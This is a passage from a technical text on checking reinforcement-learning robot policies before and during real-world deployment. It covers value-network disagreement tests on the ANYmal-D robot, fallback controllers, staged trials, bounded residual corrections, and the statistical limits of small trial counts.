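2. Record a few runs on the real system under an existing controller that is known to be safe.
3. Compute how much the value networks disagree about the recorded states and actions.
4. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold set from familiar runs, widen the training range, continue training and check again. Otherwise, deploy the policy.

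The check was tested on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, with ten recorded runs. After training with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body, the networks disagreed too much and the check blocked deployment. The policy trained with changes of up to 3 kg passed, then walked on concrete, carpet and smooth terrazzo with a 3 kg load and completed every 60-second trial. These trials used the approved policy, so they do not show whether the blocked one would have failed. In simulation, though, greater disagreement went with lower returns.

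The method needs representative recordings from the real system and varies only one parameter at a time. The recordings also come from the old controller, which may never visit the states that the new policy will reach.

The same measure of disagreement could serve as an alarm during operation, with the old controller taking over when disagreement is high. If the threshold were set so that 5% of familiar runs exceed it, about five in every hundred normal runs would trigger a false alarm. The alarm may also come too late, for example after a robot has already struck a sliding puck. It may also fail to go off when the policy has learned the wrong goal. If every value network has learned to ignore the coin, their estimates can all be similar while the agent runs past it.

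### Trials on the real system

In the end, only the real system contains all the real physics. Trials can start with low risk and expand in stages:

1. Send the same commands to the real system and the simulator, and check that the real motion falls within the spread of the simulated ones.
2. Run the policy at low speed or with limited force, with a safe controller ready to take over.
3. Extend the speed, load and range of conditions gradually, and return to an earlier stage if the behaviour differs from the simulation.

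The designer can limit the force of a learned policy by letting it make only small corrections to a conventional controller, as in the powertrain study. Yonezawa and colleagues prove that the system's state then eventually stays within a distance of zero given by

$$c_w\bar w+c_u\bar u+c_\Delta\bar\Delta,$$

where $\bar w$ limits the outside signals and disturbances, $\bar u$ limits the learned correction, and $\bar\Delta$ limits the difference between the real system and the model. The constants come from the design of the conventional controller. Reducing $\bar u$ reduces the harm that a bad policy can do, without any assumption about which parameter values it trained on. But the designer has to supply $\bar\Delta$, and Yonezawa and colleagues justify a fixed limit only within the normal operating region. If a wrong mass or damping value causes larger errors as the motion grows, the guarantee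 may fail just when the designer needs it most.

Real trials are also few. By the zero-failure formula, success on seven randomly chosen robots still allows a failure rate of up to 35%, and repeated trials on the same robot count as one. An oil company cannot test a policy on its reservoir beforehand, because a single episode lasts years. It can still compare the reservoir's first measurements with those from the simulated fields, and fall back on conventional closed-loop management if the real measurements fall outside the simulated range.
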